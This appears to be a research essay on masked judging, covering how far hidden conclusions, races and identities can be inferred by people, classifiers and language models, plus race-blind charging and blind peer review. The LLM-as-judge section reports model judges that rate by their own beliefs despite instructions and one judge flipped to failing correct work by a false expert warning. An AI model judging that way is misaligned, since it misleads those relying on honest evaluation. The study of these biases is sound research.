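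The readers who will respond can be hard to predict. Brown University (2019) describes an experiment by Wetts and Willer on coded racial appeals about welfare. White liberals who scored high on a scale of racial resentment and read the coded statement had the most negative attitudes to welfare compared with a control group. Conservatives did not become less supportive of welfare after reading either the coded statement or an openly racist one. Recruiting equal numbers of liberals and conservatives would not have identified the sensitive group without a measure of resentment. The experiment measured opinions about welfare, not whether readers noticed the racial content, so some may have reacted to that content without recognizing it.

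Neutral testers could badly underestimate what partisans infer. Suppose that a masked argument about assisted dying contains a phrase from one campaign's leaflets. If 10% of neutral testers and 60% of committed campaigners recognise the phrase, and the rest guess the side at random, the testers will be right 55% of the time and the campaigners 80%. Suppose also that recognising the side restores the full gap of 1.2 points between congenial and uncongenial arguments, and that people who don't recognise it show no bias. The testers' result would then imply a remaining bias of 0.12 points, but the bias among campaigners would be 0.72 points.

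These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments measured such a gap for masked arguments. The effect should be largest in disputes with a long history of campaigning. The hospital's choice between a lottery and waiting time has few slogans to recognise, so neutral testers should do about as well as anyone. In a familiar dispute, a researcher could ask campaigners from both sides to mark all the phrases they recognise before masking the arguments, so that an editor can replace them.

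## What language models and other classifiers recover from masked text

Campaigners who mark up an argument find only the phrases they know. A computer can compare millions of phrases and measure how strongly each one indicates a side, and a language model can also reason about which conclusion the premises support. Researchers can use both abilities to check a mask, but a language model acting as a judge has them too and may use them to infer the hidden conclusion.

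### Inferring a party from a minute of speech

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, measured how much the wording of speeches in the US Congress reveals about the speaker's party. Their data run from 1873 to 2016 and contain 508,352 distinct two-word phrases. These speeches were not masked, and party membership reflects more than a position on one question, but the measure works for any collection of texts with two sides.

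Imagine an observer who starts with no idea of the speaker's party, hears one phrase, and knows how often each party uses it. If the phrase makes up a share R of what Republicans say and a share D of what Democrats say, then by Bayes' rule the observer should be R/(R + D) sure that the speaker is a Republican. Partisanship is the probability that this observer assigns, on average, to the speaker's true party:

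partisanship = ½ × Σ R × R/(R + D) + ½ × Σ D × D/(R + D),

where each sum covers every phrase. The value is 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common.

Suppose that speakers use only two phrases, "death tax" and "estate tax", and that Republicans choose the first 60% of the time and Democrats 40%. Partisanship is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so one phrase reveals very little about the speaker's party. Ten independent choices of this kind would raise partisanship to 0.65. Longer real speeches also reveal more. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that a one-minute speech, which contains about 33 usable phrases, had a partisanship of 0.54 in 1874, 0.57 in 1990 and 0.73 in 2008.

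These values are not the share of guesses that would be correct. In the two-phrase example, partisanship is only 0.52, but an observer who always names the more likely party is right 60% of the time. Partisanship limits the range of possible guess rates, and the exact rate depends on how evenly the clues are spread across speeches.

Partisanship also improves the earlier model of a calibrated judge, which underestimates the remaining bias if some arguments are easier to recognise than others. The remaining bias is B × (2 × partisanship − 1), where B is again the full gap of 1.2 points, and this formula holds even when the judge's confidence varies.

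| Year | Partisanship of a one-minute speech | Possible guess rate | Gap left, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 0.54 | 54–64% | 0.10 |
| 1990 | 0.57 | 57–69% | 0.17 |
| 2008 | 0.73 | 73–84% | 0.55 |

A human judge might infer less than the imaginary observer, which knows the exact frequency of every phrase, as no reader does. But the judge might also infer more, because the observer ignores reasoning and would not notice that both premises of the hospital argument count against waiting time.

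A speaker's choice of words within a topic reveals much more about their party than their choice of topic does, and it accounts for most of the rise in partisanship since the early 1990s. This is somewhat encouraging for editors, who can replace a phrase like "death tax" but usually can't change the subject. The amount of leakage also depends on the subject and the period. Partisanship rose most for immigration, crime and religion, while alcohol was fairly partisan during Prohibition but is not especially so now.

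Gentzkow and colleagues studied so many phrases that some would come mostly from one party by pure chance. When they randomly reassigned speakers to parties, the standard estimate of partisanship stayed far above 0.5, although there was no real difference left to detect. Without a correction for this, language seemed to have been even more partisan in the past than it is now. A classifier trained on a hundred masked arguments can also pick up chance patterns, so researchers should test it on writers who were not in its training data and repeat the test with the sides shuffled.

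### From premises to a missing conclusion

Software can't complete an argument just by counting phrases. Researchers in argument mining, which uses software to find and analyse arguments in text, were working on ways to complete arguments before today's language models existed. *Generating Informative Conclusions for Argumentative Texts* (2021) describes an early plan in which the software infers the conclusion's target, meaning what it is about, then infers the writer's stance towards that target, and then puts the two into words.

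*Target Inference in Argument Conclusion Generation* (Alshomary, Syed and colleagues, 2020) proposed the plan but attempted only the first step, inferring the conclusion's target. Human annotators found the inferred target reasonably adequate in 89% of cases. This does little to weaken a mask, because the mask has to hide the stance, and most judges already know that they are reading about assisted dying.

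Another early approach was to give a system two texts and ask only whether they were on the same side. This was supposed to require only the ability to recognise similar arguments, not knowledge of the dispute. Körner, Wiedemann and colleagues (2021) achieved the best results of the time in *On Classifying whether Two Texts are on the Same Side of an Argument*, but their system did not generalise well. A system that could do this reliably would threaten masked judging even if it could not tell which side a text was on. If it sorted forty masked essays into two piles, one essay with an obvious conclusion would reveal the side of the other thirty-nine.

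Newer models can usually name the side directly. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, gave several models an argument and a thesis and asked whether the argument was for or against the thesis. The best model, GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, was right 91.9% of the time on arguments from debating websites, where always answering "for" would have scored about 61%. On single sentences about topics such as abortion and the death penalty, it scored 78.0%. That test was harder because it allowed a third answer, "not an argument", which was correct for more than half of the sentences. BERT, an older language model, had scored about 58% on the same sentences.

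This is close to guessing the side of a masked argument in a known dispute, since a masked judge usually knows the question too. The 91.9% probably overestimates leakage somewhat, because some entries from the websites restate the conclusion instead of giving a premise. The models also had trouble with implicit criticism and complex arguments. Still, under the earlier model, a judge who guessed the side with 91.9% accuracy would keep at least 70% of its bias if it was calibrated and 84% if it treated its guesses as certain.

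### Model judges that rate by agreement

A judge that can infer every hidden conclusion is harmless if it favors neither side. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models are neutral in this way by asking 15 of them to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7, including assertions that offered no evidence. In one example, the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 scored 1 and the claim that it cannot scored 6. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither sentence contains an argument.

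All 15 models showed this bias. The average gap between false or harmful claims and their negations was under one point in some models and 3.4 points in the worst. Telling the models to judge only the rhetoric, whether or not they agreed, did not help. None of the four prompts that Zahraei and colleagues tried removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation, and explicit instructions to be independent made it worse in 35–43% of conditions. In 88% of the failures they analysed, the model gave a high score even though the missing evidence was noted in its written reasoning.

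The bias also affected longer texts. GPT-4o-mini rated well-written essays arguing for a harmful stereotype 2.76 points lower than essays with the same structure arguing against it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 0.24 points. When two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, the models favoured the debater on the true side.

To rule out the defence that a true claim should be more persuasive than a false one, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts to get right. They trained one copy of a small model on 1,002 documents praising Anvik and another on 836 documents criticising him. After the praise, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the ratings of some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. After the criticism, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These are the most extreme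 cases, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points.

The experiment shows that a model's beliefs can cause its ratings, but not that those beliefs are unreasonable. A model that has read a thousand documents praising someone has some reason to believe the praise, just as a person would. The models' failure was that they could not follow instructions to set their beliefs aside.

Most of these numbers concern claims that developers train models to reject, and so may overstate the bias on a question such as assisted dying. But the problem also occurs with moral claims that almost everyone accepts. One model gave 7 out of 7 to the statement that Black people should be allowed to own property, and 1 out of 7 to the same statement about White people.

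### Why such a judge is hard to blind

The models in these experiments could always see the claim, so the gaps measure how much bias a mask would have to remove. Suppose GPT-4o-mini could infer a hidden side as accurately as GPT-5.2 did on the debating websites. Its 2.76-point gap on essays would then shrink to about 1.9 points if it was calibrated, or 2.3 if it treated its guesses as certain. This is only an illustration because it combines results from different models and texts, but a mask that left nearly two points of bias would be a weak remedy.

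A language model has also read far more campaign material than any human judge, so it should recognise more slogans and dog whistles. Like a human judge, it may find one side's premises less credible without inferring which side they support.

Better evidence does not reliably solve the problem either. In a fact-checking test by Zahraei and colleagues, models received an authoritative document that contradicted what they had learned in training. For misinformation claims, Gemma-2-9b ignored the document about 90% of the time and OLMo-3-7B ignored it 19% of the time. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports a similar failure in judges that grade answers against a reference answer, and that common changes to the prompt did not fix it.

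A hint about the verdict can outweigh evidence that the judge has checked itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judge confirmed that a program had correctly moved all 200 rows of a database, but still gave the program a failing grade after a false warning from a supposed expert. A model's own guess about a hidden conclusion might influence its rating in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

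When the judge is a model, researchers can ask a fresh copy of it to guess the side without affecting any ratings. The copy has the same knowledge and biases as the judge, while a separate group of people could not match human judges so exactly. Researchers still can't tell from the copy's guesses whether the judge infers the side unprompted, so they would also need to compare ratings with and without a label naming the side.

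### Models that see a party label

*LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) repeated the Austrian experiment on immigration statements with four language models in place of human coders. Each model read all 200 statements, both without a party label and with the labels of four parties, and classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

The Green label made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and the label of the radical right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. Unlike the human coders, the models also responded to the labels of the centre-left and centre-right parties. A model's rating was especially likely to change if it had called the statement neutral without a label, so the models seem to have used the party to interpret statements whose text was unclear. Telling the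 models to ignore the party did not remove the effect.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers's analysis of the original data helps settle the conflict over how the human coders reacted to the radical right's label. The coders were more likely to read a statement as negative when they saw that label.

It is less clear how much more the labels swayed the language models than they swayed people. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), reports that the Green label raised positive answers by 46 points among language models and 22 among people, using the same statistical model for both estimates. The 13.9 points come from a more conservative analysis of the same language-model data. That analysis uses a different statistical model, so the lower figure does not show that people were more easily swayed.

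The labels mattered much less in a second set of 200 statements, mostly on less divisive subjects, where Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic difference between parties. A label apparently affects a model's reading only if the model already associates the party with a position on the subject. Models may similarly lack strong associations about who favours lotteries in hospitals.

### Hiding the score but not the reasons

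In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) masked another judge's score, which is closer to a conclusion. Two copies of a model, one told to be strict and the other lenient, scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5. They then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores over four rounds. In a masked version, the researchers removed the scores and replaced every number in the written reasons with a placeholder.

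They wanted to know whether seeing a number pulled judges towards it and away from the right mark. If so, masking should have brought the final scores closer to those of human markers. Instead, averaged over six models, it did the opposite:

| | Essays, scores visible | Essays, scores masked | Summaries, scores visible | Summaries, scores masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gap between the two judges | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
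| Typical error compared with human marks | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly helped the judges coordinate. The result varied between models, and on the essays two of the six models came slightly closer to the human marks when scores were hidden. On average, a judge working alone did better than either version of the exchange.

Judges could still infer much of the hidden score from the reasons. The marking guide for essays defines a 4 as having "minor weaknesses" and a 2 as having "major flaws", so a judge who reads that an essay has only minor weaknesses can largely infer the number. Each judge also knew whether the other was strict or lenient. The researchers did not ask the judges to guess the missing scores, but the marks suggest that the judges picked up some of the hidden information. The strict and lenient copies of Qwen3.5-9B started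 about a point apart. On the essays, they ended 0.02 points apart with scores visible and 0.19 apart with scores masked, so most of the convergence remained without the numbers.

The judges may have converged because they inferred each other's scores or because they found each other's reasons convincing. The same ambiguity arises when judges read the premises of an argument whose conclusion is masked. To separate the two effects, researchers could have a fresh copy of the model guess the score from the masked reasons, then check whether the judges moved most when the score was easiest to guess.

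### Rewriting until a guesser fails

If a model can find the clues that reveal a side, it can also help to remove them. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this to protect the privacy of people who write online. The clues can be subtle, as in a comment that names no place but mentions walking over to see the "left shark" after final exams. A reader who remembers the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show can infer that the writer lived in Glendale.

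The method, called adversarial anonymisation, uses two models:

1. A guesser reads the text and tries to infer facts about the writer, such as age, sex and location.
2. A rewriter receives the text and the guesser's inferences, and removes or blurs the clues behind them.
3. The guesser reads the new version, without seeing the old one, and tries again.
4. The loop ends when the guesser can no longer infer any of the facts, or after a fixed number of rounds.

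Staab and colleagues tested this on 426 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the facts from the original comments, 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting and 41.6% after five. A commercial tool that blanks out names, places and similar details reduced the figure only to 66.3%. Two rounds of rewriting with the guesser's feedback hid more facts than five rounds without it.

In a study with 50 people, ratings of how well the text kept its original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Readability stayed at about 0.9, so how smoothly a text reads doesn't show whether its meaning has changed. The commercial tool scored lower on both, with 0.47 for meaning and 0.38 for readability.

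Broad facts were harder to hide than specific ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 still inferred the writer's country 46% of the time, but the city only 1%. The side an argument takes is probably hard to hide too, like the country, because many small clues point to it and removing one leaves the others.

The loop would need a different stopping rule for arguments. A guesser choosing between two sides is right half the time by luck, so one wrong guess shows very little. Researchers would have to track how often the guesser is right over many arguments from both sides, or measure its confidence.

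The loop also can't remove the premises. Suppose the guesser infers that a masked argument supports assisted dying from the phrase "pain that no drug relieves", and the rewriter balances it by adding that drugs do control most patients' pain. In the next round, the guesser might still infer support for legalisation from the two premises together. The rewriter can only remove that clue by weakening a premise or adding an objection, and the judge would then be rating a different argument.

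A second test could catch this. After each round, people who can see the conclusion would rate how well the premises support it, and the loop would stop when that rating began to fall. The guess rate at that point would estimate the leakage floor. The estimate would apply only to that guesser, since Staab and colleagues warn that one with more capability or background knowledge might still succeed. Researchers should therefore use the strongest model available and also a simple classifier, since classifiers have picked up clues in redacted police reports that people missed.

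The rewriter may also have belief bias and weaken arguments more when it disagrees with them. Researchers could check for this by running side-swapped pairs through the loop. If arguments for legalisation lost 0.2 points of rated support and arguments against it lost 0.6, the rewriting would have introduced bias, even if nobody could guess which side any argument supported.

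## What happens when institutions mask information

Prosecutors, journals and research funders have hidden information from people making real decisions, and some have measured how much those people could still infer. Most hid facts about a person, such as race or name, and a few journals hid a study's findings. None hid the conclusion of a moral argument, so these cases are most useful as examples of how to test masking and as evidence on whether masking that lets people infer some of the hidden information still changes decisions.

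### Race-blind charging

American prosecutors rely largely on a police report to decide whether to charge an arrested person. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes software that hides race from prosecutors, and reports a pilot on about 400 felony cases in a large district attorney's office. The software removed explicit mentions of race, physical descriptions such as hair and eye colour, names and nicknames, and locations. It also removed police officers' names, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer is stationed.

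Blacking out all of this information could have made a report impossible to follow, so the software replaced each item with a label. It changed a victim's name to "Victim 1" wherever it appeared, and it replaced the description "Black male" but kept "black jacket". In a test on 30 reports, the software made 97% of the redactions that a human made, and 93% of its redactions were correct.

Prosecutors reviewed each case twice. On the first working morning after the suspect entered jail, a prosecutor read the redacted report and a few other details, such as the proposed charges and the suspect's age and sex. The prosecutor then chose "charge", "probably charge", "probably discharge" or "discharge" and gave a brief reason. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full report, looked at any photographs or video, and made the final decision. If it differed from the preliminary one, the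 prosecutor had to explain the change in writing.

### How much the redacted reports revealed

The researchers measured leakage by AUC, which here is the chance that a guesser ranks a random case with a Black suspect above a random case without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The human guesser was a member of the research team who had experience reading unredacted reports from the same county.

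| Guesser | Material | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Full report, without the suspect's recorded race | 0.92 |
| Classifier | Redacted report | 0.75 |
| Human | Redacted reports, in pairs | 0.70 |
| Human | Redacted reports, one at a time | 0.65 |
| Classifier | Alleged crime only | 0.63 |

The last row shows the leakage that masking can't remove, because a prosecutor has to know what crime the police allege, and in this county the type of crime was a weak clue to race.

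The redaction hid race nearly perfectly from the human guesser, but less well from the classifier. Reading one redacted report at a time, the human scored 0.02 above the floor. The classifier scored 0.12 above the floor with the same redacted material and 0.29 above it with the full report, so by this measure about 40% of the removable information was still there. The Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* says the software hides race "close to the theoretical limit", which fits the human's results better than the classifier's.

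The classifier had an advantage because it learned from hundreds of cases labelled with the suspect's race, while the human had seen only 15. A prosecutor who has worked in the county for years may be more like the classifier. The confidence intervals for the human and the classifier overlap, so the true difference could be small. But Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that a prosecutor might notice clues that their human guesser missed.

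The floor for a masked argument is probably much higher, because an alleged crime is only loosely related to race.

### Charging rates and changed decisions

Prosecutors charged 57% of the cases that had a blind review and 52% of those that did not. The two groups were not strictly comparable, because a supervisor could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review. After adjusting for differences such as the type of crime and the suspect's record, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.4. Charging rates within each racial group were also similar with and without redaction, though the estimates were imprecise.

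The mask may still have worked. The researchers also examined six years of the office's earlier decisions and found no significant difference between the charging rates of Black, Hispanic and White suspects in similar cases. With so little bias to remove, even a perfect mask would have barely changed the charging rates. A study of whether a mask reduces belief bias would likewise need to check first that judges show this bias when they can see the conclusions.

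Prosecutors changed their preliminary decision in 144 of 416 cases, or 35%. They dropped 95 cases they first meant to charge and charged 49 they first meant to drop. These changes don't measure racial bias, because prosecutors saw photographs, video and later reports for the first time at the second stage.

The share of cases that prosecutors wanted to charge fell from 68% at the first stage to 57% at the second. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may have been harsher towards people they knew only by a label, or may have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence. Prosecutors may also have chosen "charge" when they were unsure, to avoid explaining later why they had charged someone they had first meant to release. If so, the rule requiring explanations distorted the blind decisions, although it was meant to protect them.

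The rule may not restrain prosecutors much either. Poggio (2025), in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, reports that district attorneys have found leeway to change a decision, partly because they can cite the additional evidence they see at the second stage.

A two-stage review may suit arguments better, because the second stage would reveal only the conclusion. A judge could rate the premises with the conclusion hidden, then read the conclusion and revise the rating, giving a written reason. Some revisions would be justified, since a conclusion can claim more than the premises support, but that should lower the ratings of supporters and opponents alike. If supporters of legalising assisted dying raised their ratings of arguments for it while opponents lowered theirs, the difference between the two groups' revisions would directly measure belief bias. If judges had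 already inferred the conclusion at the first stage, this would underestimate the bias, because the first rating would already include some of it.

### California's mandate

In January 2025, California began requiring all its prosecutors to make an initial decision without information about race. The state's rules tell offices to hide race, names and skin colour, but not locations. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested how much these rules hide. They developed bc2, a redaction tool that half of California's 58 county prosecutors' offices use. It also removes locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour.

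They collected 1,445 police reports from 36 states and had a language model score each kind of clue, such as neighbourhood or clothing, for how strongly it suggested that the arrested person was not White. A statistical model then predicted race from the scores, leaving out the clues that each redaction method should remove. The AUCs compare cases from the same county, because prosecutors know which county they work in.

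| Clues available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.82 |
| What the state's rules leave | 0.70 |
| What bc2 leaves | 0.63 |
| Only what a prosecutor has to know | 0.53 |

If the signal is measured from the floor of 0.53, the state's rules remove about 40% of it and bc2 removes about two thirds. An office could therefore follow the state's rules perfectly and still leave more than half of the signal it could have hidden. These figures assume that redaction never misses anything, but in a separate test bc2 left at least one name, mention of race or physical description in 3.3% of the reports.

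A weak guesser can make a text look safer than it is. Walia and colleagues also trained a model on numerical summaries of the unredacted reports, but its AUC was only 0.67, probably because the sample was too small to learn from. By that measure, an unredacted report would reveal less about race than one redacted under the state's rules.

Some information reached prosecutors from outside the redacted text. Outside Los Angeles, the offices that supplied 2025 figures recorded about 8,000 cases in which a prosecutor could not complete a blind review. In about 3,700, the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. Missed redactions were a reason in only about 1,100. A judge who had already read an essay with its conclusion included would be just as hard to blind.

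Walia and colleagues also warn that masking may lead people to assume the worst about everyone. If most suspects in a county come from a disadvantaged group, a biased prosecutor might assume that every anonymous suspect does and treat them all harshly. Similarly, a judge who assumed that every masked argument came from an opponent would score them all lower, which matters if each one has to reach a pass mark.

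Whether blind charging reduces bias is still unknown. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial planned to cover 49,000 cases at five sites. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but gave no results. The trial's researchers calculated that, at the planned size, it would have an 81% chance of detecting an effect if blind review removed 90% of a racial gap of 2.75 percentage points, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

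Poggio reports that a study in Yolo County, which adopted the software in 2021, found no significant difference in charging by race. That finding alone can't show whether masking had any effect. Prosecutors told the developers that blind review adds about 20% to the time they spend on a case.

### Reviewers who guess the author

Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (*Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, 2017) analysed 2,819 reviews from three software conferences. The conferences hid authors' names and asked reviewers to name an author if they thought they knew one. Depending on the conference, 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. But when reviewers guessed, they named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time.

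Guessing was optional, so reviewers probably guessed mainly when they were confident, and some may have suspected an author without saying so. Each paper also had several reviewers, so although only a quarter of reviews at one of the conferences contained a correct guess, half the papers had at least one reviewer who identified an author. Similarly, any judge on a panel could recognise a masked argument, and that judge may tell the others.

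Reviewers who considered themselves experts on a paper's topic tried to guess who wrote it more often than other reviewers did, but their guesses were generally no more accurate. At the conference that asked what had prompted each guess, reviewers cited the paper's topic 75 times and obvious giveaways, such as references to the authors' earlier work, 31 times.

Language models can also infer authorship from a paper's topic. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models a paper's title and abstract, but not its body or reference list, and asked which of five researchers in the field had written it. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, which newer models have long since overtaken, was right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. The 20 human researchers who tried the same task were right 11% of the time, which is a strange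 baseline because it is below chance.

In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) studied race in applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They took 400 applications from Black scientists, 400 from White scientists that matched these on earlier scores and other features, and 400 more from White scientists. Three reviewers read each application in full and three others read a version without the applicant's name and institution. After scoring an application, the reviewers guessed who had written it.

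Redaction cut the share of Black applicants whom reviewers correctly identified as Black from 58% to 28%. For White applicants, correct guesses fell only from 93% to 87%. That small drop understates the mask's effect, because reviewers guessed "White" for most people, including 61% of the Black applicants whose applications were redacted. Averaging the Bang indexes for the two groups gives 0.53 for full applications and 0.19 for redacted ones, so by this measure the mask removed nearly two thirds of the leakage. Reviewers still named the applicant or research group in about 22% of redacted reviews.

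### Whether leaky masks changed decisions

In the NIH experiment, full applications from White scientists scored 0.23 points better on a nine-point scale than matched applications from Black scientists. Redaction roughly halved the gap, to 0.12 points. The reduction was not statistically significant in the preregistered test (p = 0.17), although a similar comparison with the 400 unmatched White applicants was significant.

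The gap narrowed because White scientists' scores got worse, not because Black scientists' scores improved. Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Redaction may have removed a halo effect, in which a scientist's reputation makes the whole proposal seem better. Or it may have damaged the applications, because the applicants had expected reviewers to know who they were. For example, a leading expert in a technique might not bother to prove that they can use it. Editors who remove a conclusion from a finished essay could cause similar damage, because the writer may have relied on the conclusion to make sense of the premises. Asking writers to produce the masked version themselves might avoid this.

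The remaining gap may not have come from leakage, because leaving out the reviews that correctly identified the applicant barely changed the results. The matched White applications may also have been slightly better than they first appeared, which would have left a gap even with perfect masking. They came from a large pool with better average scores, so some of the low-scoring ones had probably been unlucky with their original reviewers.

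At two of the three conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied, papers were more likely to be accepted if a reviewer had correctly guessed who wrote them than if no reviewer had guessed. Recognition may not explain this difference. At one of these conferences, the acceptance rate was 7% for papers with no guesses, 22% for papers with a correct guess and 25% for papers with only wrong guesses, and being mistaken for someone else is unlikely to have helped that much. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers associated good work with well-known researchers, so a paper's quality may have prompted the guess.

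Randomised trials of hiding authors' names from reviewers have had mixed results. An early trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, found that masking worked for 73% of reviewers and that reviews of masked papers were somewhat better (3.5 compared with 3.1 on a five-point scale). A later meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found no clear effect on review quality or on how often reviewers recommended rejection. The rejection rate is a poor measure of bias, because a mask that helped unknown authors and hurt famous ones equally would leave it unchanged. A three-year trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* compared groups of authors instead, and Lab Manager reports that the groups' results became similar when reviewers did not know who the authors were.

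Masking can also fail when nobody guesses the hidden information. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) describes an algorithm that chose patients for extra care without data on their race. It used past spending on health care as a measure of need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill the Black patients were. A judge who doubts one side's premises without knowing which conclusion they support is biased in much the same way.

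### Judging a study without its findings

Results-blind review is the closest that existing institutions come to masked judging. Referees read a study's rationale and methods, but not its results, and recommend whether to publish it.

The case for hiding findings resembles the case for hiding conclusions. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The abstract reports a strong bias against results that contradicted the reviewers' theoretical views. According to *Can you trust the published literature?*, reviewers found fault with the methods when the findings were negative and accepted the same methods without question when they were positive.

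A larger experiment found the same kind of bias. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two medical journals read one of two versions of a paper. One version reported that a treatment made a difference and the other that it did not. Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97% of the time and the other 80% of the time. They also scored the positive version's methods higher (8.2 compared with 7.5), although the methods sections were identical.

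It is less clear how much this bias affects what journals publish. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions and found no statistically significant difference in the odds of publication between positive and negative studies. The estimated odds were 1.3 times as high for positive studies, but the confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the result is consistent with a substantial bias or none.

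Trials of results-blind review have been small. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) describes a special issue of a political science journal for which authors submitted papers without results. According to its abstract, the journal received 19 submissions and published three. The editors, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Results Free Review* (2016), thought that the process had worked well and that referees had put a lot of effort into assessing theory and research design.

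Hiding the results also changed what referees valued. Findley told Retraction Watch (*We're blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?*, 2016) that papers without a strong theory had very little chance, because referees kept asking for tests of important hypotheses. Referees and authors also found it very hard to argue coherently about what a null result would mean. Judges of masked arguments might also give more weight to what they can still assess, such as whether the premises are true.

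The journal *BMC Psychology* piloted a two-stage review, which Button, Clark and colleagues describe in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*. Referees first accepted or rejected a paper on its rationale and methods, then read the whole paper. The journal could reverse an acceptance only if the results or discussion departed from the stated aims and methods without good reason. This rule was stricter than the one for prosecutors, who could change their decision for any reason they were willing to write down.

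When Button and colleagues reported on their pilot of results-blind review, authors had agreed to take part for only 14 of the first 50 papers, and only six of those 14 had received a first decision. The pilot had no comparison group, so it could show that the procedure was workable but not that it reduced bias. No one seems to have published a figure for how often referees in results-blind review infer the missing findings.

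Referees can usually tell from a paper's hypothesis what the researchers expected to find, but not whether they found it. Suppose that 80% of submitted studies confirm their hypothesis. A referee who always guesses "confirmed" will be right 80% of the time. But because the guess is the same for every paper, it can't distinguish between papers (its AUC is 0.5) or lead the referee to favour some over others.

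The methods could reveal more if the authors wrote them after seeing the data, for instance by mentioning an extra test that makes sense only if the main result was a surprise. Findley and colleagues' pilot also let authors submit plans for studies they had not yet done. These plans could not leak findings because there were none yet. Masked judging has no equivalent, since a writer normally knows the conclusion when choosing the premises.

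Results-blind review hides a study's findings but not its hypothesis, which can also bias referees. The reviewers in Mahoney's experiment objected to results that went against their own theories, and a referee who reads the hypothesis can still see which theory a study might support. The hypothesis corresponds more closely than the finding to an argument's conclusion, and referees need to see it to judge whether the methods test it well.

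## Does masking work only for unfamiliar or technical moral questions?

Masking hides little from readers who have followed the dispute over assisted dying, because they quickly recognise its arguments. It may hide more on questions that few people have argued about, such as how a hospital should break a tie between patients, but readers may have hardly any belief bias on those questions for masking to reduce. This weakens the case for institutions to reserve masking for unfamiliar questions.

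### Leakage and stake

The earlier model of a calibrated judge can show how leakage and stake combine. Assume that judges with a high stake rate congenial arguments 1.2 points above uncongenial ones when they can see the conclusions, and that judges with a low stake show a gap of 0.12 points. Assume also that judges guess the hidden side with 90% accuracy when leakage is high and 60% when it is low. Masking then changes the gap as follows:

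| | High stake | Low stake |
|---|---|---|
| High leakage | 1.20 to 0.77 points (assisted dying) | 0.12 to 0.08 points (hospital tie) |
| Low leakage | 1.20 to 0.05 points | 0.12 to almost 0 |

Masking removes the most bias, 1.15 points, when leakage is low and stake is high. It removes only 0.04 points for the hospital tie. The hospital argument may fully reveal which side it supports, but few judges care whether the hospital uses a lottery.

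On these numbers, the mask removed ten times as much bias from the assisted-dying ratings as from the hospital-tie ratings. A researcher who measured only the gap under the mask would find 0.77 points for assisted dying and 0.08 for the hospital tie, and might report that masking works for unfamiliar questions and fails for familiar ones.

Masking therefore suits unfamiliar questions only if there are some on which judges have a stake but can't tell which side an argument supports. Low bias under a mask doesn't show this on its own.

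### Dividing over a technology few people knew

In December 2006, the law professor Dan Kahan and others surveyed about 1,850 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures and particles. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that 81% had heard little or nothing about it. About 1,500 people said straight away how its benefits compared with its risks. The other 350 first read two short paragraphs, one listing benefits such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and cheaper energy, and the other listing possible risks, including harm to people who breathe in the particles and spying by invisible devices.

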